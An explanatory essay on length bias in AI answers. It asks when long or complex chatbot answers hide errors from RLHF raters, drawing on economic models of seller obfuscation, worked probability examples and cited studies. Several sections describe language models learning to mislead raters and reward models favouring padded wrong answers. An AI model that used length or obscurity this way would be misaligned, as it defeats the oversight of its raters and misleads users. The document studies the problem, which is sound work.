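# Strategic obfuscation and length bias in AI answers

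## When is a long answer obfuscation and when is it useful detail?

Length bias is a preference for longer AI answers even when shorter ones are equally good. It matters because developers train chatbots partly on the choices of raters, who read two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. Preferring long answers is partly reasonable, since more text can contain more useful detail. But more text also takes longer to check, and a rater may miss an error in a full page that they would have caught in a single sentence. If raters prefer long answers because they miss the errors, the length works as obfuscation, a term economists use for when sellers benefit from making their offers hard to compare.

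*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a set of test questions, pairs "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" with right and wrong answers of several lengths. The short wrong answer is one sentence describing the cat as a thought experiment about quantum entanglement, in which the animal is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct term is superposition, meaning that one thing is in two states at once, whereas entanglement is a link between two particles. The long wrong answer makes the same mistake with headings and bold type, and adds a box, a radioactive atom and some poison. Across the benchmark's chat questions, the short wrong answers average 40 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), or a sentence or two, while the long formatted ones average 489, most of a page.

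The page probably makes the mistake harder to find for a rater who half remembers the story. It describes the atom and the poison correctly, and a run of familiar facts can make the wrong term look right too. A rater who knows some physics might find the mistake more easily, because the wrong term now appears three times, twice in bold, and nothing in the description of the box involves two linked particles.

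A programming question from the same benchmark asks for a program that rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. The short version doesn't comment on the rounding, while the longer version falsely claims that the built-in function rounds halves away from zero, as the task requires. This claim helps a reader who knows Python find the bug, but it reassures a reader who doesn't about the one thing they should question.

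### How raters' choices shape a chatbot

Developers use such judgments to shape a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard method, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect two answers to the same prompt, and ask a rater which is better. They record the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. The rater may have weighed correctness, clarity and politeness, all of which is reduced to a single comparison, as Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray*.

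Next, the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical account of paired contests. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the model sets the probability that a rater prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the recorded pairs.

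Finally, the language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developers update the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, they now also train on automatic checks of the result, which need no rater.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want, such as a correct answer, from what hurried raters approve and what the reward model scores highly. Raters can overvalue length, and a reward model can then copy or exaggerate that preference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one reward model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and the same sentence with the wrong term, "entanglement", 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66. Read as Bradley-Terry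 scores, these numbers imply a 54% chance that a rater would prefer the longer wrong sentence to the correct one. This is a chosen example from a single 2024 model, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common or large it is.

The fitted scores also reveal little about why length wins. Suppose an answer's score were u × quality + v × length. The Bradley-Terry formula would then depend only on the differences in quality and length within each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, makes the general point that choices can reveal only the parts of a reward that change the reward gap between answers. If both answers in every pair were equally long, v could not be estimated. If the difference in length were always exactly proportional to the difference in quality, no amount of data could separate the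 effects of the two. Even a positive v would not show whether raters learned more from the longer answers or failed to notice their flaws.

### Length, padding, density, formatting and complexity

Length is only a count of words, characters or tokens. Padding is added text that gives no new information relevant to the question. For example, adding "That is a fascinating question with many sides" to the cat answer would make it eight words longer without telling the reader anything more about the cat. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, created an extreme case of padding by pasting the same answer three times.

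Information density is the number of checkable claims in a message of a given length. "Schrödinger, born in Vienna in 1887, won a Nobel Prize in 1933 and described the cat in 1935" makes at least four in 18 words. Some studies use the term for a different count. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) counts fact-checkable claims per conversation, so a model can score higher by writing more, even if its sentences are no denser. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports claims per message (12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or about two each), which is closer to the first definition but doesn't adjust for message length.

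Formatting covers headings, lists, bold type, links and emojis. It often comes with extra content, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Lambert contrasts one plain sentence of advice on sleeping better with a version full of headings and lists, but the second version also contains more advice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted text with plain prose that had the same content. Two people judged 30 such pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so they may have had no preference.

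Complexity is the broadest of these terms and covers any feature of a message that makes its content harder to judge accurately. Length is one source of complexity, but often a weak one. A three-line proof that skips the hard step may be much harder to judge than a long recipe. Headings can even reduce complexity by showing a rater where to look.

Complexity is obfuscation when it wins favour by making an answer harder to judge accurately, rather than by informing the reader. Nobody can tell from the text alone why complexity wins favour, so the text alone can't settle whether it is obfuscation. Obfuscation also doesn't require intent. A rater who misses an error and chooses the answer rewards whatever hid the error, even if neither the developer nor the model was trying to hide anything. Wen and colleagues likewise describe the misleading behaviour they study as unintended.

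### Why raters might favour length

Longer answers tend to get higher ratings, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings. There are at least three explanations, and they make different predictions when the long and short versions of an answer are both right or both wrong in the same way.

The most charitable explanation for the preference for longer answers is that they inform better. If so, raters should prefer answers with more relevant detail, but not answers with more padding. They should also catch errors in long answers at least as often as in short ones, because the added detail gives them more to check against. Hu and colleagues found roughly this pattern for preferences. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones, while an answer pasted three times lost to the original. But their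 judge was GPT-4, and its ability to spot a repeated paragraph is little evidence of how a tired person would respond to subtler padding.

The effects of length and substance are harder to separate in human data. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of cases. The researchers then had annotators judge pairs again with the length order reversed, but they still could not separate length bias from substance, since rewriting an answer to a new length may also change its quality.

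Another possibility is that raters treat length as a sign of effort or thoroughness. If so, padding should raise ratings nearly as much as useful content does, at least until the padding becomes blatant, and right and wrong answers should gain about equally. The effect should fade when raters have the time and motive to read closely. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who behaved much like this, skimming for keywords and scoring answers on how complete they looked.

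Or length may make errors harder to find, because readers have limited attention and the mistake sits among many more true statements. If so, length should increase approval mainly for wrong answers. Right answers have no error to hide, and might even lose some approval because they are also harder to confirm when longer. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found a hint of this effect in medical answers, where an automated checker caught errors less often in longer answers. But the correlation was weak (−0.16), and length accounted for only 35 to 43% of the differences between the models that wrote the answers. The models with longer answers may simply have made subtler errors.

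Testing these predictions requires care in choosing which answers to lengthen. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of either roughly 171 or 477 words. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct solution equally often at either length. This is a good test for length bias, and it found that an older reward model favoured the verbose version while several newer ones penalised it. It can't show whether length hides errors, because the incorrect solution never gets longer. Liu and colleagues vary both answers, comparing three styles of correct answer with three styles of incorrect answer, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses their design. The comparison still needs to be run on people, who should be asked whether each answer is correct as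 well as which one they prefer.

### Counting the errors that raters miss

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that raters recognise as wrong, and the false approval rate is the share they accept as correct. The two add up to 100% when raters must accept or reject every answer. On a graded scale they may add up to less, because a middling rating counts as neither. In *EduPanel* (2026), for instance, experts rated their agreement with an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and low agreement counted as detecting an error. They detected 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs.

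Suppose raters judge 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, first in short versions and then in long versions with the same errors. They reject 60 of the wrong answers and approve 80 of the right ones in the short versions. The table shows two invented outcomes for the long versions.

| | Short | Long, raters more lenient | Long, errors harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (detection rate) | 60 | 50 | 50 |
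| Wrong answers approved (false approval rate) | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Right answers approved | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.84 |

Both long columns have the same detection rate. Only the share of right answers rejected shows that raters became more lenient in one case and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in the other. The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the threshold for acting. It is calculated as d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected), where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the short versions, that is 0.25 + 0.84. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for the same separation in studies of people who oversee AI.

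If length hides errors, raters should detect fewer of them, but leniency can also lower the detection rate. A rise in preference for longer answers is even weaker evidence of obfuscation. A rater may know that both answers are wrong and pick the longer one because the rest of it is useful. In the training record, this choice looks like any other win for the longer answer, even though the rater missed no error.

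In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people rated an AI's answer as more likely to be right when its explanation was longer. To test whether length also made wrong answers harder to spot, the researchers calculated how often a right answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.50. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the AI only stated how certain it was, and a statistical test moderately favoured no real difference. This fits the shortcut account better than the concealment account. However, people did only slightly better than chance even without long explanations, so the study could hardly have found a large drop.

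Longer justifications can also make AI judges more likely to reject correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges audit restaurant recommendations, changing only the labels on the evidence and the accompanying account of how the recommending model had checked its work. The judges detected 99.3% of errors with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one. Rejection of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible judge, but barely changed in the two strongest models. The researchers link the effect to the claims of verification more than to length alone. They also kept the review that exposed each error visible throughout, so there was very little chance for a longer account to hide the error.

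## Why do sellers make their offers hard to compare?

Around 2000, shoppers could find cheap computer memory on Pricewatch, a website that ranked the offers of dozens of small retailers by price. Such a list should leave sellers little room for profit, since every shopper can see who is cheapest. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, describe how the retailers made their offers harder to compare. Some advertised a memory module for $1 and then charged $40 for shipping. Pricewatch capped the fee for standard shipping at $11, but one company gave those orders low priority and told customers that they might wait two weeks. Other retailers attached bad terms to their cheapest offers, such as no warranty and a 20% charge on returns. On a few websites, the researchers never found the advertised price.

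The most popular tactic was to advertise a deliberately low-quality module at about cost, then try to sell visitors a better one. One order page came with several upgrades already selected, so a buyer who wanted only the advertised module had to untick them. An honest retailer could hardly avoid this tactic, because a decent module at a fair price would appear on the list below dozens of cheaper offers.

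Ellison and Ellison collected hourly prices for a year and obtained sales and cost records from a firm that ran two of the websites. A 1% increase in the price of the cheapest modules cut their sales by roughly 17 to 33%, depending on the type of memory. A seller whose customers are this sensitive to price would normally earn a margin of 3 to 6%, but this firm averaged about 12%. Its margins were almost zero on low-quality modules and 16 to 27% on the better ones.

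Part of the explanation is that buyers compared only some of the prices. The firm's two websites sold identical products, so a well-informed buyer of a high-quality module had no reason to care what either site charged for a low-quality one. Yet buyers of high-quality modules favoured whichever site ranked higher on Pricewatch's list of low-quality modules. Apparently many of them followed the list to one site and never checked the other.

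Upgrades also raised profits in a way that didn't depend on customers being uninformed. Low advertised prices mostly attracted bargain hunters, who rarely paid for upgrades. When one of the sites topped a list for larger modules, 63% of the units it sold were low-quality, compared with 35% when it was in tenth place. Cutting the advertised price brought in less profitable customers, which gave sellers a reason not to cut it. Ellison and Ellison estimate that this effect would lift margins to between 8 and 13%, close to the actual figures for three of the four types of memory. But their estimate relies on the price sensitivity they measured, which obfuscation may already have reduced, and they had no market without obfuscation for comparison.

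### How one firm gains by wasting shoppers' time

Sellers as a group can charge more when shopping is difficult, but that doesn't explain why any one of them would make it difficult. If they could all agree to obfuscate, they could agree to charge more instead. *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) shows why a single firm might waste its customers' time without any agreement.

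In their model, N firms sell the same good. A share μ of shoppers learn every price without spending time on search, while the rest visit firms in random order and can stop after any visit. Visiting firm i takes time τ + tᵢ, where τ is unavoidable, such as the drive to the shop, and tᵢ is a delay that the firm chooses. The delay can stand for a long sales pitch, extra pages to click through or a complicated list of fees. Firms set their prices and delays at the same time. Shoppers who have to visit firms know roughly what prices and delays to expect, but they learn a particular firm's price and delay only by visiting it.

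Shopping for a total time t costs a shopper g(t). In the main version of the model, g is convex, meaning that each extra minute costs more than the one before. Suppose g(t) = t²/100 dollars for t minutes. A ten-minute visit to a second shop then costs $3 after ten minutes in the first shop, and $5 after twenty. A shopper who expects to save $4 at the second shop will go there after ten minutes in the first but not after twenty, so the first shop can keep the customer by taking longer.

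More generally, a shopper who has spent time t₀ and found a best price of p₀ keeps searching if

E[g(t₀ + τ + t) − g(t₀)] < V(p₀), where V(p₀) = ∫ D(p)F(p) dp from the lowest price up to p₀.

The left side is the expected cost of another visit, and V(p₀) is the expected gain from it. D(p) is the quantity a shopper buys at price p, and F(p) is the probability that a firm charges p or less. A delay at the current shop raises t₀, which makes the next visit more costly.

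Because delaying shoppers raises their later search costs, the most expensive firm can profit by keeping them longer and raising its price. Suppose the highest price in the market is $50, while a monopolist would charge $80. The firm charging $50 never sells to fully informed shoppers, who can always find a better price. It sells only to people who happen to visit it first, and they are just willing to pay $50 rather than keep looking. They would leave if it charged $51, unless it also kept them a little longer. The firm could profit in the same way at any top price below $80, so in equilibrium the top price must be $80. The argument works even if delay raises later search costs only slightly, because the firm can make its price increase just as small.

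A cheaper firm can also win the informed shoppers, so not every firm charges the top price. Each firm picks its price at random from a range in which every price earns the same expected profit. With two firms and half the shoppers informed, a firm at the top of the range sells to a quarter of the market, and a firm at the bottom sells to three quarters. Production costs nothing in the model, so the lowest price must be a third of the highest.

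Obfuscation must occur if, without it, a shopper who met the monopoly price pₘ would go on to another firm. In symbols, some firms must choose a positive delay when

g(2τ) − g(τ) < V(pₘ),

provided that the uninformed shoppers find it worth visiting even one firm. With the cost function above and an unavoidable ten minutes per visit, the left side is $3. If visits already take so long that nobody would make a second one, firms have no need to add delay. A monopolist has no need to either, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Faster websites needn't lower prices: when τ falls, firms add enough delay to keep prices exactly where they were, though Ellison and Wolitzky doubt that real firms offset the change so completely. Obfuscation hurts even the informed shoppers, who waste no time but pay higher prices.

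These results assume that delay costs the firm nothing. If it does cost something, the firms with the lowest prices use none and the firm with the highest price uses the most. Between those extremes, a higher price doesn't always mean more delay.

Another version of the model drops convexity, so that every minute is equally burdensome, and assumes shoppers don't know how long it normally takes to get a price. Someone who spends an afternoon getting a quote from one builder may expect to lose another afternoon to the next. Shoppers observe a total time of τ + θ + tᵢ, where θ is unknown but the same for every firm, and they can't directly separate θ from the firm's own delay, tᵢ. A firm that adds delay can therefore make the whole market look slow, which economists call signal-jamming.

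In equilibrium, the delay fools nobody, because shoppers expect it and allow for it. But if a firm stopped delaying its customers, they would conclude that searching is quick across the whole market and go elsewhere. Firms must also add enough delay to hold customers even when θ is at its lowest possible value, so they almost always waste more time than they need to. This excess delay can lower prices, because people would stay at home if they expected both a tedious search and a high price, but shoppers still end up worse off.

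### Which models need naive buyers?

The shoppers in Ellison and Wolitzky's model understand that firms may waste their time, and stopping early is still their best choice. By contrast, in Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), firms keep hiding charges only if enough buyers are naive and never think about them. These are charges that firms could reveal at almost no cost, such as the price of printer ink. If all buyers were rational, they would assume that a hidden price was a high one, and firms would do better to publish their prices.

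In Gabaix and Laibson's main example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend $20 on extras such as parking, which cost Hilton nothing, so competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80. A rival could offer rooms for $100 with free extras and warn Hilton's guests about the charges. But a guest who knows about the charges can avoid them with $10 worth of inconvenience, which makes the Hilton room equivalent to $90, still less than the rival's $100. The warning costs Hilton money without winning the rival any customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and it explains why competition may not end hidden charges even when advertising is free.

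The model in Carlin (2009), *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, is harder to classify because researchers disagree about whether its buyers are naive. In the model, complicated prices keep some buyers from learning what each firm charges, which gives firms market power. Firms tend to make their prices more complex as competition increases. Janssen and Kasinger (2022), in *Obfuscation and Rational Inattention*, group the model with others in which naive buyers choose at random. Ellison and Wolitzky instead read it as a model in which buyers see how complex the market is overall and sensibly decide whether to learn all the prices or none. Kalaycı (2015), in *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, ran an experiment based on Carlin's model. When a computer played the buyers, sellers with high prices chose complex prices more often than sellers with low prices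 did, but the evidence for this was weaker with human buyers.

In Janssen and Kasinger's own model, buyers have limited attention. They decide how much effort to put into learning about prices and usually end up with only a rough idea of them. Two firms may both obscure their prices and charge more, but only if learning about prices takes enough effort and neither firm looks much better than the other at the outset. Otherwise, a firm gains by being transparent and trying to win the whole market. Buyers use their attention well, but their initial beliefs can be wrong, and they don't use the firms' incentives to predict prices.

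### Complexity in experimental markets

In *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, Fehr and Wu (2021) had 272 laboratory participants trade imaginary phones for 20 rounds in groups of six sellers and ten buyers. Sellers set a visible price for a basic phone and could attach up to six extra features, each with its own value and price. Buyers had to accept or refuse the whole bundle. They uncovered features one click at a time, with a two-second wait between clicks and a small charge for every second. Judging an offer took only simple arithmetic. To see what the same market would look like without obfuscation, the groups also played ten rounds in which the screen showed each offer's overall value.

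When buyers could see that value, they soon captured 97% of the available gains from trade. When they had to search for it, and the features were worth more than they cost to make, buyers captured 11% at first and about 68% in the long run. High prices accounted for 58% of what they lost, and failure to find the best offer for another 37%. More than half of the buyers typically missed the best offer, and they didn't get better at finding it with practice.

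Sellers seem to have used complexity on purpose. Phones that could have delivered their extra value with one feature had 4.6 features on average. The computer set the value and price of each feature at random within the seller's totals, but sellers could redraw as often as they liked, and they tended to keep lists that began with the best features. A buyer who stopped early saw only the attractive part of the list. Buyers who looked at more offers examined less of each one. About 70% of those who opened a single offer examined at least four fifths of its features, while about 75% of those who opened all six examined fewer than two fifths.

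In six of the markets, features cost as much to make as they were worth to buyers. A basic phone could provide all the available gains, so the features only made offers harder to judge. Gaudeul and Sugden (2009), in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, had argued that buyers can defeat this kind of complexity by sticking to offers that are easy to compare. Something similar happened in three of the six markets, where complexity fell until buyers were choosing phones with an average of 1.4 features and keeping almost all the gains. A seller who added two features made about 1.2 fewer sales per round, even after allowing for prices and values.

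Fehr and Wu suggest that buyers learned whether a long list of features meant a good deal. Where features added no value overall, phones with more of them tended to be worse deals. Where features did add value, phones with more of them were usually better deals, even though sellers kept part of that value, so buyers had little reason to avoid complexity and it lasted.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show why pure complication survived in the other three markets, where sellers took about as much as they did with valuable features. Three markets of each kind is also a very small sample. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Effects of Price Complexity on Market Outcomes* (2024) gives another reason for caution, because prices and buyers' mistakes both increased in its experiments when sellers could split a single price into as many as 16 parts, which added nothing of value.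 In the 2025 version of their paper, Fehr and Wu still conclude that pure complication is fragile and that useful extras make obfuscation stable.

### From shoppers to raters

None of these economists wrote about people who judge AI answers, so applying their models to raters is an inference. The clearest parallel is limited time. A tired rater probably finds the tenth minute of checking harder than the first, as in the convex model. Time spent on one answer also leaves less for the other, so the rater, like Fehr and Wu's buyers, must choose between reading one closely and skimming both.

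It isn't clear that the longer answer benefits from delaying the rater. A delayed shopper buys from the shop that caused the delay and never sees the other price. But a rater normally has both answers on the screen, and one who runs out of time on the long answer may miss mistakes in the short one. Suppose a rater has four minutes and reads at a steady pace. The short answer takes two minutes to check and the long one takes six, and each contains one mistake that is equally likely to be anywhere in the text.

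A rater who starts with the short answer will certainly find its mistake and has a one in three chance of finding the mistake in the long one. A rater who starts with the long answer has a two in three chance of finding its mistake and never reaches the short one. If both orders are equally common, raters catch each mistake half the time, and length gives no advantage. The long answer gains an advantage only if raters spend less time per word on it, for instance by spending two minutes on each answer.

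Raters can also see how long an answer is before they read it, whereas Ellison and Wolitzky's shoppers learn how long a delay is only by sitting through it. Signal-jamming therefore explains long answers poorly, because a rater who has just read one can see that the next answer is short. It might better explain less visible kinds of complexity, such as a dense proof that makes the whole question seem too hard to check. Raters can also skim or stop halfway, while the model's shoppers can't leave a shop until they know its price.

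Fehr and Wu's results suggest when raters might resist length. Long AI answers often contain more useful material, so raters have some reason to like them, just as Fehr and Wu's buyers had reason to like phones with many valuable features. That preference could help a long answer with a hidden mistake. Obvious padding should be easier to resist, and Hu and colleagues' AI judge did reject answers pasted three times. But Fehr and Wu's buyers saw their earnings after every round, while a rater who never finds out which answers were wrong has much less chance to learn when length is a bad sign.

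Other parts of the economics don't apply to AI answers. An answer has no price to raise once the rater stops looking. The nearest equivalent to a higher price is a flaw, but training rewards a flaw only if it helps the answer win or accompanies something that does. Shops that overcharge may also lose repeat customers, whereas a rater usually judges an answer once and doesn't bear the consequences.

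Unlike independent firms, the two answers may come from the same model, which isn't necessarily choosing a length to keep the rater away from a rival. Training could still produce something like the expensive firm's strategy, because it reinforces whatever scores well. If slightly longer wrong answers win slightly more often, the model will produce more of them. All shops can earn more when shopping gets harder, but one answer must still lose each comparison, however long both become. That limit doesn't apply when a reviewer accepts or rejects a single answer.

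## When does complexity win approval from a reviewer?

A reviewer judging a single answer can only accept or reject it. Reading an obscure answer won't move them far from what they thought beforehand, so obscurity helps if they would have accepted the answer without reading it closely and hurts if they would have rejected it.

Suppose a rater approves any answer that seems at least 70% likely to be correct. The rater reads each answer and forms a good or bad impression of it. That impression is right 90% of the time if the answer is clear and 60% of the time if it is obscure. The rater knows these figures and how often such answers are correct. Right and wrong answers are equally likely to be obscure, so obscurity alone doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct.

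If 80 of 100 answers are correct and all 100 are clear, 72 of the correct answers and 2 of the wrong ones make a good impression. An answer that makes a good impression is therefore 97% likely to be correct (72 out of 74), and the rater approves it. Of the other 26 answers, 8 are correct and 18 are wrong. Each is 31% likely to be correct, well below the threshold, so the rater rejects them.

If all 100 answers are obscure, 48 right ones and 8 wrong ones make a good impression, so each of these has an 86% chance of being correct. Of the 44 that make a bad impression, 32 are right. That is 73%, still above the threshold, so the rater approves all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones.

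Now suppose only 40 of the 100 answers are correct. If the answers are clear, 36 correct ones and 6 wrong ones make a good impression. The rater approves these 42 because 86% of them are correct, and rejects the other 58, of which only 4 are correct. If the answers are obscure, 24 correct ones and 24 wrong ones make a good impression. A 50% chance of being correct isn't high enough for approval, so the rater rejects everything.

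| | 80% correct, clear | 80% correct, obscure | 40% correct, clear | 40% correct, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct after a good impression | 97% | 86% | 86% | 50% |
| Chance of being correct after a bad impression | 31% | 73% | 7% | 31% |
| Approved, all answers | 74% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Approved, right answers | 90% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Approved, wrong answers (false approval rate) | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

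So when raters approve by default, obscurity can raise approval, but with these figures it does so only when between about 78% and 95% of answers are correct. Below 78%, raters reject even an obscure answer if it makes a bad impression. Above 95%, raters are so confident that they approve even clear answers that look wrong, so obscurity can't raise approval any further.

Mild obscurity can also lower approval. When 80% of answers are right, writing that lowers the accuracy of the rater's impressions from 90% to 75% cuts approval from 74% to 65%, because more right answers look wrong and the rater still relies on those impressions. Approval jumps to 100% only when accuracy falls below about 63%.

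### The reviewer's bias

*Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) models a reviewer who, unlike the rater in this example, can choose how closely to read. Perez-Richet and Prady wanted to explain the common complaint that auditors, credit-rating agencies and academic referees face needlessly complex material, look at it too lightly and approve too much of it.

A sender has a product that is good with probability p, and knows whether it is good. The sender chooses how complex to make the report that describes it, written κ. The reviewer sees how complex the report is and chooses a level of understanding, ℓ, which costs c(ℓ, κ). The cost function satisfies

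c_ℓ > 0, c_κ > 0 and c_ℓκ > 0.

The first two conditions mean that reviewers need more effort to understand more of a report, and more effort when the report is more complex. The third means that complexity also increases the effort needed for each further bit of understanding, much as one more step takes longer to check in a dense proof than in a plain one. Reviewers therefore settle for understanding less of a complex report, although they may still work harder on it.

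Approving a bad product costs the reviewer ω_v, and rejecting a good one costs ω_r. The reviewer has a validation bias if

(1 − p)ω_v < pω_r.

The left side is the expected loss from approving everything unread, and the right side is the expected loss from rejecting everything unread. So a reviewer with a validation bias is one who approves by default. Perez-Richet and Prady stress that they don't mean a psychological flaw. If the inequality points the other way, the reviewer has a rejection bias.

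The rater in the worked example has a 70% threshold, which fits a loss of 7 for approving a wrong answer and 3 for rejecting a right one. When 80% of answers are correct, the average loss per answer is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 for approving everything and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for rejecting everything, so the rater has a validation bias. When 40% are correct, the average losses are 4.2 for approving everything and 1.2 for rejecting everything, so the rater has a rejection bias.

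After reading, the reviewer approves if

p/(1 − p) × λ > ω_v/ω_r,

where λ is how many times likelier a good product is than a bad one to make that impression. For the rater in the 80% case, p/(1 − p) is 4 and the right side is 7/3, or 2.33. A bad impression of a clear answer has a λ of 0.1/0.9, which brings the left side down to 0.44. A bad impression of an obscure answer has a λ of 0.4/0.6, which leaves it at 2.67, and the rater approves. Poor understanding moves λ towards 1, so the decision depends more on the default. Complexity thus makes a reviewer with a validation bias more lenient and one with a rejection bias stricter.

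Senders of bad products can use any level of complexity that senders of good products can, so they copy the level those senders choose. Perez-Richet and Prady argue that both will settle on the level that is best for good products. They compare this with the natural level, at which a good product takes the least effort to describe.

If the reviewer has a rejection bias, good senders never raise complexity above its natural level, because doing so would make the reviewer both stricter and worse at recognising good products. Under a validation bias, extra complexity still makes the reviewer worse at recognising good products, but also more willing to approve them. So complexity can rise above the natural level only under a validation bias, and even then it may not.

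It does rise if even the closest reading tells the reviewer little. When impressions follow bell curves, it is enough that the reviewer's ability to tell good from bad, d′, can never exceed

√(2 ln[pω_r / ((1 − p)ω_v)]),

provided that approval is valuable enough to the sender and that simplifying a report below its natural level doesn't save money. For the rater in the 80% case, this limit is about 1.04. If complexity costs senders nothing, as is nearly true of extra words from a chatbot, the same condition takes them to the highest complexity available.

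Added complexity always leaves the reviewer worse off in this model. In the 80% case, the reviewer loses 38 points per 100 clear answers, from 2 wrong approvals and 8 wrong rejections. The loss rises to 140 points per 100 obscure answers, even though the reviewer makes the best choice available, which is to approve them all.

### Why good answers may be obscure and bad ones clear

In the 80% case, obscurity also raises the approval of right answers, from 90% to 100%. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) studies this possibility in a model where a designer chooses both the quality and the complexity of a product. The customer wants only good products, but the designer earns more from a bad one, perhaps because it is cheaper to make.

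They measure complexity as the chance that the customer's impression is wrong, from zero to one half. The clear answers above have a complexity of 0.1 and the obscure ones 0.4. The designer can raise or lower complexity but doesn't fully control it, since some subjects are inherently hard. The customer can tell how complex the product is, but not whether the designer made it so.

Asriyan and colleagues call a customer optimistic if they would buy after an impression that revealed nothing. An optimistic customer accepts any product that is complex enough, while a pessimistic one rejects it. A clear, correct answer always runs some risk of looking wrong, so an optimistic rater may reject it. Making the answer obscure removes that risk. Asriyan and colleagues give the example of a sound tax reform that already has enough support to pass. Its author would rather voters didn't read it, because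 they might misunderstand it.

By contrast, a designer with a bad product may simplify it in the hope that the rater makes a mistake. A pessimistic rater approves a wrong answer only after reading and misjudging it. Such approval happens 10% of the time if the answer is clear and never if it is obscure.

The designer chooses which products to complicate based on how confident the customer is beforehand. When confidence is low, the designer simplifies everything. As confidence rises, the designer complicates some of the bad products, then all of them, and finally the good ones as well. Complexity is therefore a warning sign when confidence is middling, but the customer can't infer quality from it at either extreme.

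All this holds only if customers can misjudge even a simple product. If they could judge simple products perfectly, the designer would make only good products and keep them all simple.

Length isn't a consistent sign of a wrong AI answer either. *KAIO* (2025), a set of difficult questions in Korean, found no detectable difference in length between right and wrong responses for most models. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong. By contrast, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses tended to be longer for nearly all the models it tested. Both studies measured output that includes models' reasoning on hard problems, and harder problems may produce both more text and more mistakes. Neither study shows how length relates to quality in justifications written to win over a rater.

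### Demand, alignment and competition

Asriyan and colleagues also identify high demand as one reason products become more complex. A customer who badly wants the product, or has no good alternative, accepts it on weaker evidence, which makes bad products more profitable. The designer then makes more of them, so average quality falls. Average complexity rises only because of this larger share of bad products, since the designer complicates bad products at least as often as good ones.

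The designer's interests are more closely aligned with the customer's when the designer earns nearly as much from good products as from bad ones. Once this alignment is strong enough, both quality and complexity rise. The designer makes more good products, customers come to trust them, and trusting customers are easier to win over with complexity. If chatbots' answers become more complex over the years, that alone doesn't show that the answers are getting worse.

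Adding some designers who prefer to sell good products doesn't improve average quality at first, because the other designers respond by making more bad ones. Average quality improves only once the others are making nothing but bad products. Even the well-meaning designers complicate their products if customers are trusting enough.

In this version of the model, competition improves quality and reduces complexity because a customer who rejects one product may meet another designer. The better that chance, the more the customer demands. In market search models, by contrast, sellers gain by making it harder to visit a rival. *Strategic Complexity*, Malenko's (2018) discussion of an early draft, suggests that competition could also increase complexity if designers use complexity to make their products stand out.

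In the worked example, whether obscurity wins more approval can depend on how easily the reviewer can get another answer. Suppose another answer is easy to request, so the reviewer raises the threshold for approval from a 70% chance of being correct to 75%. The reviewer now rejects obscure answers that make a bad impression, because they are only 73% likely to be correct. Approval of obscure answers drops from 100% to 56%, while approval of clear ones stays at 74%.

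### Comparisons and graded scores

These results concern a reviewer who accepts or rejects one product. According to *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), a lone sender who has to meet an acceptance threshold never offers the reviewer full information. But developers often train chatbots on comparisons between answers, where obscurity has a different effect.

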